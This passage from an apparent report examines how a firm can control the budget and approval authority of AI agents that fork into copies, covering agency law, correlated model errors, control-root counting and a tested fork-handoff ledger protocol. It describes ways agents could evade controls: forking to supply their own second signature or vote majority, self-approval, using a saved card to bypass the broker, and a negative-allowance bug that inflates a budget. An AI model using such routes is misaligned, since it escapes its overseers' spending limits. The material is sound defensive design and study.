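Putney notes in *Joint Agents* that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a principal has authorized agents to act jointly or separately. Business partners acting as agents can usually act separately. In *Unterberg v. Elder*, a New York case from 1914, the court treated a power given to three named agents as "a grant to them collectively". It added that the words "jointly and severally" would have bound each party separately to the contract's promises but would not have changed who had to exercise the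 power. A firm could likewise make A and B each responsible for a delivery while requiring both to approve the payment.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, bases an agent's actual authority on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. A firm that set one limit of $100 has given its copies little reason to believe that it wants them to spend $175 in total. But that reasoning doesn't settle whether either copy may spend the remaining $75 alone.

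These rules are for people someone chose to appoint, whereas a fork can produce a second holder that nobody chose. They are still useful models for writing a grant. A firm can write "severally" to let either copy place orders alone, or "jointly" to require both. It can also require a majority. In an English case reported by ICLR, the court upheld a power of attorney with the added instruction that "any decision should be made by a majority of attorneys".

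The grant should also specify what happens if a holder is lost. Under the *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* in the Irish Statute Book, if a joint attorney dies, loses capacity or is disqualified, the others may continue unless the document expressly provides otherwise. This avoids deadlock, but if there were only two attorneys, the remaining one acts alone. A firm that requires two approvals to catch mistakes would probably prefer to appoint a replacement.

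### Whether two approvals are safer than one

Let p be the chance that a copy wrongly approves a bad order, and let r be the correlation between the two copies' errors. Write X = 1 if A wrongly approves and X = 0 if it doesn't, and define Y in the same way for B. Both variables have mean p and variance p(1 − p), so their covariance is r·p(1 − p). The chance that both copies wrongly approve is the mean of XY, which is the product of the two means plus the covariance:

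P(both wrongly approve) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

A second approval also blocks some good orders. Suppose each copy wrongly refuses 10% of good orders, with the same correlation. With p = 0.1, the results are:

| Correlation r | Bad orders that pass | Good orders that at least one copy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

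With one approver, both figures would be 10%. At r = 0.9, B wrongly approves 91% of the bad orders that A wrongly approves, so B's signature adds little protection.

Requiring a second approval can't make a bad order more likely to pass if p stays the same, but the firm may rely on it too much. If the firm raised its spending limits because it assumed a 1% error rate, and the true rate were 9.1%, it would make about nine times as many bad purchases as it planned for.

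### Correlated errors between language models

Researchers have measured shared errors in several ways, only some of which give an r that fits the formula. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Two closely related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

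These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. For a yes-or-no approval, two wrong answers always match, so the percentages can't serve as r. Another of their experiments, in which one model marked other models' answers, is closer to approving an order. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It marked a wrong answer as correct when it had made the same mistake.

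*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. The paper cites earlier research in which the correlation for human forecasters was usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If approval errors also had a correlation of 0.77, 7.9% of bad orders would pass. But the figure may not apply to approvals, because a forecast is a probability and an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

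Correlation also varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran each model five times on difficult science questions. Its measure of agreement on wrong answers ranged from 0.465 to 0.021 across four illustrative pairs. A firm could therefore gain much more from some choices of second model than from others.

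Adding models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This is partly because the models shared errors and partly because the vote included weaker models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a rule requiring all 15 to agree would have accepted a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions. It would also have rejected the correct answer whenever even one model was wrong.

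*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) reports the nearest measurement to copies of one agent. Bara repeatedly gave the same small model a memo about an invented company and asked it to work out the company's revenue from three figures. The errors in repeated readings of a memo had a correlation of 0.719. If they had been independent, averaging 32 readings instead of using one should have reduced the variance of the error from 7,627 to 2,678. The measured variance fell only from 9,177 to 7,510.

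None of these five studies forked a working agent and asked its copies to approve the same order. Forked copies also share a conversation and a plan, which could make their errors more alike than those of separate calls to one model. If the copies then work on different tasks for a week, their errors may become less similar. Until someone measures these effects, a firm has no good reason to assume that r is low.

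### Why agreement is not always evidence

Bara's main subject is how much a second report adds to a first. Let Θ be an unknown fact, such as whether an order is sensible. Let R be the reports already received and Z a new one. Bara calls Z an epistemic Sybil extension if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

which means that someone who knows R learns nothing more about Θ from Z. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one participant pretends to be many.

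For example, suppose a report is right 70% of the time, the order is equally likely to be good or bad, and two reports both call it good. If the second report merely copies the first, the chance that the order is good is still 70%. If the two are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

The broker receives the same two reports in both cases. Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports can give the correct probability in both, and that with these numbers any such rule must be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them.

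Comparing the wording of A's and B's reasons doesn't solve this. Bara tested a filter that grouped similar explanations and counted each group as one source. Changing the style of the explanations altered the filter's average count by 1.425, but increasing the true number of sources from one to four altered it by only 0.040. The test was deliberately artificial and covered only one filter, but it shows how two copies could seem independent just by phrasing their reasons differently.

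Reports from the same source aren't necessarily worthless, because a second reading can catch a slip. For numerical estimates with equal correlation ρ, Bara's model values m reports at

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. If ρ were 0.719, two copies would be worth 1.16 independent estimates and eight copies 1.33. No number of copies would be worth more than 1.39.

Giving the copies different evidence helps more. Bara combined 16 reports as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The range contained it only 40% of the time when all 16 reports came from one memo, but 92.7% of the time when each came from a separate memo. The firm could therefore have B check the supplier's bank details against old invoices instead of rereading the quotation that A used. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because B might still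 misread the invoices in the same way A would.

### How a fork supplies the missing signature

A second approval is a weaker check when both approvers tend to make the same errors, even if nobody intends to cheat. Forking can remove the check altogether, because A and B can approve a large order by themselves if the payment system counts their signatures separately.

Giving each copy its own key, the remedy for confused credentials, doesn't prevent this, because both signatures are genuine and come from different keys. Requiring more signatures only delays the problem, since the copies can fork again.

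Majority votes fail in the same way. If five agents have one vote each and one of them forks until there are five copies of it, the copies hold five of the nine votes. An attacker may not need a majority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes research on debates between agents in which a minority of agents under an attacker's control used confident arguments to pull the others towards the attacker's choice.

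The number of accounts can also be a poor guide to the number of people behind them. The same paper reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only around 17,000 human principals, or about one for every 88 agents.

### Counting sources of control

Zhu and Wang address copied signers by counting who controls them. In their scheme, a register assigns each signer a control root, meaning the party that ultimately controls it. They use this when a modified agent asks to go live. An approval counts only if:

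- the approver isn't the new agent itself;
- the approver's control root differs from that of whoever proposed the new agent;
- the approval names the exact agent and the contents that the approver accepted.

Renamed accounts, descendants and cloned processes can't count as independent approvers. Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, an agent can't go live using only approvals that it controls. The firm could apply the same test to large orders:

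| Who signs | Different identifiers | Different control roots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | Refused |
| A and a new helper that A created | 2 | 1 | Refused |
| A and the manager | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
| A and the accounts department's agent, which uses the same model | 2 | 2 | Accepted, though both may make the same mistake |
| A and an account in the manager's name that A secretly controls | 2 | 2 in the register, 1 in reality | Wrongly accepted |

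Under this test, approval from both copies counts as one signature. The firm can still ask B to check A's orders, but a large order needs someone else's approval as well.

As the fourth row shows, an approver under separate control can still make the same errors. If the accounts department's agent runs on the same model as purchasing's, nobody in purchasing can force it to approve an order, but it may miss the same forged invoice. For large orders, the firm needs an approver that purchasing doesn't control and that is unlikely to make the same errors, probably a person or a well-chosen different model with its own evidence.

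The last row is harder to fix. Zhu and Wang's test program compares control roots in a fixed list declared in advance. It doesn't verify who is sending a request or who really controls an account. If the list wrongly gives two accounts separate roots, an assumption of the proof is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The manager could accidentally cause the same failure, for instance by letting a fork of A handle approval requests.

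Bara describes a similar limit for evidence. Records can show that two reports came from the same document, but they can't prove that no unknown source influenced both. Participants also have a reason to hide a common origin if independent reports carry more weight. To be cautious, the firm can treat signers of unknown origin as sharing one control root. Some legitimate approvers would then have to wait to be verified, and the firm would still accept a convincing false record.

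### Votes and resources when minds can be copied

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers copied votes on a much larger scale, among future digital minds that might have conscious experiences and interests of their own. If every such mind had an equal vote, those that copied themselves fastest could become a large majority and control taxes, welfare payments and property law.

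They suggest first asking what society would do if humans could duplicate themselves. They expect that countries would change their constitutions so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most "voting-clones". For example, people who copied themselves might have to share their own voting power with their copies.

Requiring joint approval would give the purchasing agent's copies, A and B, half a signature each. Together they could supply the agent's one signature but not the second. If they disagreed, the firm could treat the signature as withheld. In an election, by contrast, their two half-votes would cancel out.

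Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds had an equal claim to a government basic income, rapid copying could exhaust the available money, and equal payments would eventually fall below what a human needs to live. Favouring those who gain most from each dollar would direct the money to digital minds that are cheap to run. They mention quotas as a possible limit on reproduction, along with a bond that parents would have to post to cover their offspring's needs.

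Such limits are harder to justify for minds with moral status than for a firm's software. Shulman and Bostrom note that similar restrictions on humans would infringe reproductive liberty, and warn that past societies used claims of special status to excuse oppression. They ask whether people would accept the same rule for humans who could copy themselves as easily. The purchasing agent's signature exists only to protect the firm's money, so the firm can divide it between the copies without wronging either. A digital mind might have a claim to its own vote and income. Its share of a vote could shrink indefinitely, but its income would have to cover the cost of keeping it running.

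## A single protocol for the transfer, and how it was tested

When the purchasing agent forks, the firm has to divide the $75, assign the permissions, register the copies and stop the predecessor. If it does these one at a time, a crash can interrupt it partway, for instance after B has received $30 but before the predecessor has lost its $75. Zhu and Wang designed their protocol to make all these changes at once. Their preprint, published in October 2026, appears to be the most direct treatment of copied authority so far.

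### The parts of the protocol

The protocol is designed for an attacker who can control an agent's code, model and memory, fork the agent repeatedly, keep old credentials, and crash the software carrying out a fork. The limits therefore have to come from parts of the system that the agents can't change.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Register | Gives each instance a new number and records its parent, its root grant and a hash of its code and settings |
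| Ledger | Records what each instance holds, what it has spent and which ancestors the firm has revoked, and puts all changes in one order |
| Independent reviewers | Examine each proposed copy and approve or reject it |
| Coordinator | Prepares a fork and submits it to the ledger, which can refuse it |
| Broker | Checks every protected action before it takes effect |

A reviewer can be a manager or an automated test, as long as it's under different control from whoever proposed the copy. A new copy may run while the reviewers examine it, but the broker refuses its protected actions until the ledger has activated it.

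### A fork as one transaction

Suppose the employee wants A to deal with one supplier and B with the other. The firm proposes this division:

| | A, number 2 | B, number 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $45 | $30 |
| Orders and email | First supplier only | Second supplier only |
| Refund approval | Yes | No |
| Signature for large orders | Yes | No |
| Customer records | No | No |

The ledger then carries out the fork in a single transaction:

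1. It checks that the predecessor, number 1, is active and that the firm hasn't revoked it or any of its ancestors.
2. It checks that A and B have new numbers and that each names number 1 as its only parent.
3. It checks the hash of each copy's code and settings, and that an independent reviewer approved exactly that copy.
4. It checks that the request describes all the copies. The firm can't activate A today and B tomorrow, because the predecessor stops as soon as A starts.
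5. It adds up the shares. The $45 and $30 come to $75, which is what the predecessor has left, and no permission appears twice.
6. It works out which agents would be active afterwards, leaving out the predecessor, and compares their combined holdings with the firm's overall limits.
7. It fences number 1, activates numbers 2 and 3, and saves the result, all in one step.

If any check fails, the ledger changes nothing and the predecessor carries on as before.

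The predecessor might try to buy a $60 monitor during the fork. The ledger has to put one before the other. If the purchase comes first, the predecessor has only $15 left, which is less than the shares add up to, so the firm has to propose smaller ones. If the fork comes first, the broker refuses the purchase because number 1 is no longer active.

When a single successor replaces an agent, the ledger first reserves the successor's share and blocks any new spending by the predecessor while the reservation lasts. A fork needs no reservation, because the ledger checks and activates all the copies in the same transaction.

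A fork may also give the copies less than the predecessor had. Here neither copy needs the customer records, so the firm leaves out permission to access them. Each copy can pass on only what it holds, so no later fork can restore that permission. To restore it, the firm would have to make a new root grant.

### Limits on lifetime spending and current exposure

A firm may make several root grants to the same group of agents over time. Each grant has its own lifetime limit, while the population ceiling on what all live agents hold at once stays in force.

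Suppose both limits are $100 at the start, and the firm later makes a new grant of $60:

| Event | Spent under the current grant | Held by live agents | Lifetime total | Current exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent receives its grant | $0 | $100 | $100 of $100 | $100 of $100 |
| It spends $25 | $25 | $75 | $100 of $100 | $75 of $100 |
| It forks into A and B | $25 | $75 | $100 of $100 | $75 of $100 |
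| A and B spend everything | $100 | $0 | $100 of $100 | $0 of $100 |
| The firm stops both and makes a new grant of $60 | $0 | $60 | $60 of $60 | $60 of $100 |

Spending lowers the current exposure but not the lifetime total. The agents could spend $160 under the two grants together. The firm approved both sums, so this isn't authority inflation. A new grant of $150 would fail because it would put more than $100 at risk at once.

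The ledger accepts a new root grant only if no agent in the group is active. If A and B still held $75 when the firm granted another $100, the live agents would hold $175, which is above the ceiling. A new grant of $25 would fit under the ceiling, but the group's agents would then be under two grants. The protocol allows only one current root grant per group so that it can charge every action to one account. A and B would belong to the old grant, so the broker would refuse their requests. Stopping them first also ensures that none of the old budget passes into the new one.

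The new grant has to come from someone who didn't propose the new agent and isn't under the same control as whoever did. The new agent gets a new number and no parent, and earlier revocations stay on record. These rules prevent an agent from escaping its history by relabelling an old grant. They also prevent the firm from simply adding $20 to A's budget while A is working.

### What the theorems guarantee

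Zhu and Wang prove six theorems about the protocol, of which two matter most for forks.

The fork-conservation theorem shows that the copies together never receive more than the predecessor had left, and that the predecessor's remaining authority can go into only one fork. For money, this follows from the same induction over purchases and forks that proves divided budgets stay within the root grant. The theorem also covers permissions, whether the system counts their holders or allows only one holder.

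By the atomic-handoff theorem, no copy can act before the fork takes effect, and the predecessor can't begin a protected action afterwards, so they can never both use the same authority at the same time. An action that the broker accepted before the fork may still finish later. If the predecessor orders a $30 keyboard just before the fork and the shop ships it the next day, the order stands. The ledger subtracts the $30 before calculating how much the copies can receive.

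The proofs depend on ten premises, and a firm could easily fail to meet any of the three most important ones.

The theorem applies only if every protected action passes through the broker. Suppose the predecessor saved a company card number in its notes, and a shop's website accepts the card directly. B could spend $200 there while the ledger still showed $30. The theorem would still be true, because it covers only actions that reach the broker, but the firm would have lost control of its money. This premise is probably the hardest to meet in practice, since an agent with a browser or a command line may find a way around the broker that nobody thought to block.

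The register has to list every descendant with its true parent. An unregistered clone that uses A's number is still limited to A's $45. But if an employee copies B and sets up the copy as an unrelated agent with its own grant, the copy will keep running even if the firm later revokes B, and its budget won't count towards the limits on A and B.

Changes to the ledger have to take effect completely or not at all. If the ledger activated A and B before fencing the predecessor, a crash in between would leave all three able to spend. If it fenced the predecessor first, a crash in between would leave none of them able to act until someone repaired the records.

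### Results on 32 cases

Zhu and Wang tested a simplified version of the protocol on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should deny. They fixed the cases before interpreting the results.

Twenty-four of the cases concern changes to an agent. The researchers took six things that can change, such as the code, the choice of model and the rules for memory, and varied each in four ways. The program should allow a harmless rewrite or a reduction in what the agent may do, and deny an expansion or a change that bypasses a required check.

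Of the other eight cases, the program should allow two, an ordinary replacement and a new root grant. It should deny the remaining six, which are attacks:

- two copies each claim their predecessor's full allocation;
- an agent tries to gain authority by passing it through several generations;
- an offline copy returns after the firm has revoked its ancestor;
- a restored version tries to reuse its old authorization;
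- an agent approves itself;
- an old version and its replacement try to act at the same time.

For comparison, the researchers worked out how four simpler rules would classify the same cases.

| Rule | Correctly allowed, of 14 | Correctly denied, of 18 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any agent whose session and grant are still valid | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Accept only an exact match with the predecessor's code and settings | 0 | 18 | 18 |
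| Refuse any agent whose chain of delegation the firm has revoked | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Check each successor separately against its predecessor's limits | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| Use the full protocol | 14 | 18 | 32 |

On these cases, checking the session allows everything and requiring an exact match denies everything, so beating either isn't impressive. Checking each successor separately is harder to beat. It fails in only three cases, the one where two copies claim the same allocation and two others that depend on an agent's line of descent. The score of 29 doesn't measure how often the rule would fail in a real firm, because the researchers chose how many cases of each kind to include.

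The researchers sent every case to the program twice, once as a direct command and once as a message, and got the expected answer all 64 times. Both routes led to the same ledger, so the second set of runs mainly tested the translation of commands. A separate checking program accepted the records of all 64 runs and rejected 28 records that the researchers had falsified and given new, matching hashes.

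Twelve more tests examined particular rules, and the program passed them all. In one, an agent had used 90 of its 100 tokens before its replacement took over, and the replacement could use only the remaining 10. Another test has the same numbers as the purchasing agent. From a grant of 100 tokens, the ledger showed 25 spent and 75 still available to active agents after a fork.

### Crashes and two public systems

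To test recovery, Zhu and Wang stopped the program at 16 points while it was saving a replacement. After a restart, the ledger contained the complete old state in 12 cases and the complete new state in four. It never showed both agents active, or neither. The test used files on one machine, so the result doesn't extend to a ledger spread over several servers.

They also ran two rival successors through 32 different orders of commands. Each time, only one successor took over, and the broker refused the old agent. The program handled the commands one at a time, so the test doesn't show how it would behave if several arrived together.

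The last tests used two public systems. OurArk is software in which agents produce modified descendants of themselves. It created a real descendant through its own procedure, changing 162 of the 176 inherited files, and the researchers restarted that descendant in a new process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the research system that keeps an archive of self-modified agents, they made a single scripted change with its editing tool. They didn't run its full self-improvement loop, which needs outside models, containers, network access and downloaded tasks.

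In both systems, only the new version could act after the handover. The researchers then repeated the 32 cases with a descendant from each system and got the expected answers. They don't count these repeats as independent examples of evolution. The broker ran alongside the two systems, not inside them, so the tests don't show that all of an agent's actions would pass through it.

Forks received less testing than replacements. None of the 14 cases that the program should allow is a fork. The crash tests interrupted a replacement, and each public system handed over from one old version to one new version. The clearest test of a successful fork is the one with 25 and 75 tokens. The case for using the protocol for forks therefore depends mostly on the proof.

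### How far to trust the results

The same two researchers wrote the protocol, the cases, the expected answers, the four simpler rules and the checking program, which is common for a first test of a design. A perfect score shows that the program does what its designers intended, but it can't reveal an attack they didn't think of.

Other researchers can't easily check the work either. The preprint's source archive contains the manuscript but not the program, the connections to the public systems or the test records. The paper prints hashes of the result reports, so if the researchers release the reports later, readers can confirm that nobody has altered them. Readers can't use the hashes to rerun the tests.

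A bug in *Concordat* (2026), a system for agent sessions, shows why access to the code matters. When one of its agents hands work to another, the software subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, much as the purchasing agent's copies divide the $75. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $75 could have given a helper −$25 and ended up with $100, while the two budgets still added up to $75. The next version fixed this. Zhu and Wang's model rules out negative budgets, but readers can't inspect the program to check that it does the same.

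The tested program doesn't verify who sends a request, so a firm would also have to add and test credentials that only one copy can use.

### Costs for a firm

Every protected action has to pass through one ledger, so neither copy can buy anything while the broker can't reach the ledger, even though each has its own share of the budget. The test results include no measurements of speed.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, explains why no design can avoid this drawback entirely. Suppose $1 is left and a network failure separates A from B. A can't tell whether B has already spent the dollar. If both are allowed to spend it, $2 could leave the account. The system therefore has to refuse at least one of them, unless somebody decided before the failure which copy the dollar belonged to. The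 companion design stores each share separately, so a copy can keep spending its own share during an outage.

The rule that no predecessor survives a fork is awkward for short tasks. If the purchasing agent needs a helper for two minutes, it has to stop and continue under a new number with fresh approval. The protocol also has no step for returning the helper's unspent money when the helper finishes.

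In *L3M*, a parent instead stays active and lends its child part of an allowance called fuel. The runtime refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left, and the loan returns when the child retires. The purchasing agent could similarly lend B $30 and continue with $45. If B spent $10 and stopped, $20 should go back. This keeps the total constant as long as B can't spend after returning the money. The companion paper also lets a parent stay active with whatever budget it hasn't given away. Fencing the predecessor is therefore only one way to prevent double spending.

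The tested version bans shared permissions, even for placing orders, so the firm gave A one supplier and B the other. If both copies had to order from the same shop, only one could have the permission, and the other couldn't use its budget.

### Merging copies back together

After the comparison, the employee may want a single agent again, with everything the copies have learned and their remaining money and permissions. Zhu and Wang have no rule for merging copies. Copy A can read copy B's notes, but it can't take over B's money or permissions. To combine those, the firm has to stop both copies and make a new root grant.

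Money should be the easiest part to merge, but adding the copies' reported balances isn't always safe, because both may be reporting the same shared account. If their accounts are separate, and A has $15 left after buying the $30 keyboard while B still has its $30, the firm could give the merged agent $45.

In the companion paper, Zhu and Wang allow budgets to be joined only if they are current, come from the same root grant, contain none of the same money and have no money tied up in an unfinished order. One ledger has to close the old budgets and open the new one in a single transaction. If different ledgers hold the budgets, the firm can transfer the money to one of them before joining the budgets, or it can leave the budgets separate and choose one for each purchase.

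If B had placed a $20 order and received no answer, only $10 of its $30 would be free. The merged agent would get $25, and the other $20 would stay reserved until the shop confirmed what had happened to the order. Total possible spending would still be $100: $55 spent, $20 reserved and $25 available.

Each budget may also have conditions, and the merged budget must satisfy all of them. If A could buy from any supplier but B could buy only from the second supplier, the merged agent could spend the whole $25 only at the second supplier. A firm that wanted to keep A's wider choice would do better to leave the budgets separate.

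Permissions are harder to merge. If the merged agent is allowed to do anything that either copy could do, it may receive a combination of permissions that the firm had deliberately split between them. If it is allowed to do only what both could do, it may be unable to do anything, since the tested version gives the copies no permission in common. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, makes a similar distinction for actions that involve several people. Its "all-of" rule requires everyone concerned to authorise the action, while its "any-of" rule requires only one person to do so. *SARC* warns against falling back on "any-of" without saying so, because the agent may then act without an approval it needed. The safest course is to choose the merged agent's permissions afresh.

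The copies' past actions matter too. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorises a payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint, looks at a second supplier and merges the two branches. After a careless merge, the agent could ask for the same approval again or pay both suppliers.

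Their solution is a record outside the agent that shows which requests refer to the same action. If the merged agent asks for the laptop approval again, the runtime returns the earlier one. There are two ways to merge:

- The runtime can keep one branch and drop the other. It allows this only if the dropped branch has taken no recorded step and the school no longer requires that option.
- The runtime can join both branches. Each then has to finish its remaining work before the agent goes on to anything that depends on them.

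If B has already placed an order, the employee therefore can't merge the copies by keeping A and forgetting B.

Sometimes no safe merge exists, even though each branch is safe by itself. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a combined agent that must keep two plans open for a software release. The normal plan is to get approval before the release, and the emergency plan is to release first and file a report afterwards. If the agent may release the software immediately, approval would come too late for the normal plan, but forbidding an immediate release makes the emergency plan impossible. Their checker rejects the combination and produces a proof that no set of rules would work.

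Unlike Zhu and Wang, they have published their code and tests, and proofs that a computer can check. Their policies specify which sequences of actions are allowed, such as approval before payment. A firm merging A and B would still need the companion paper's rule for the money and would have to decide the permissions afresh.
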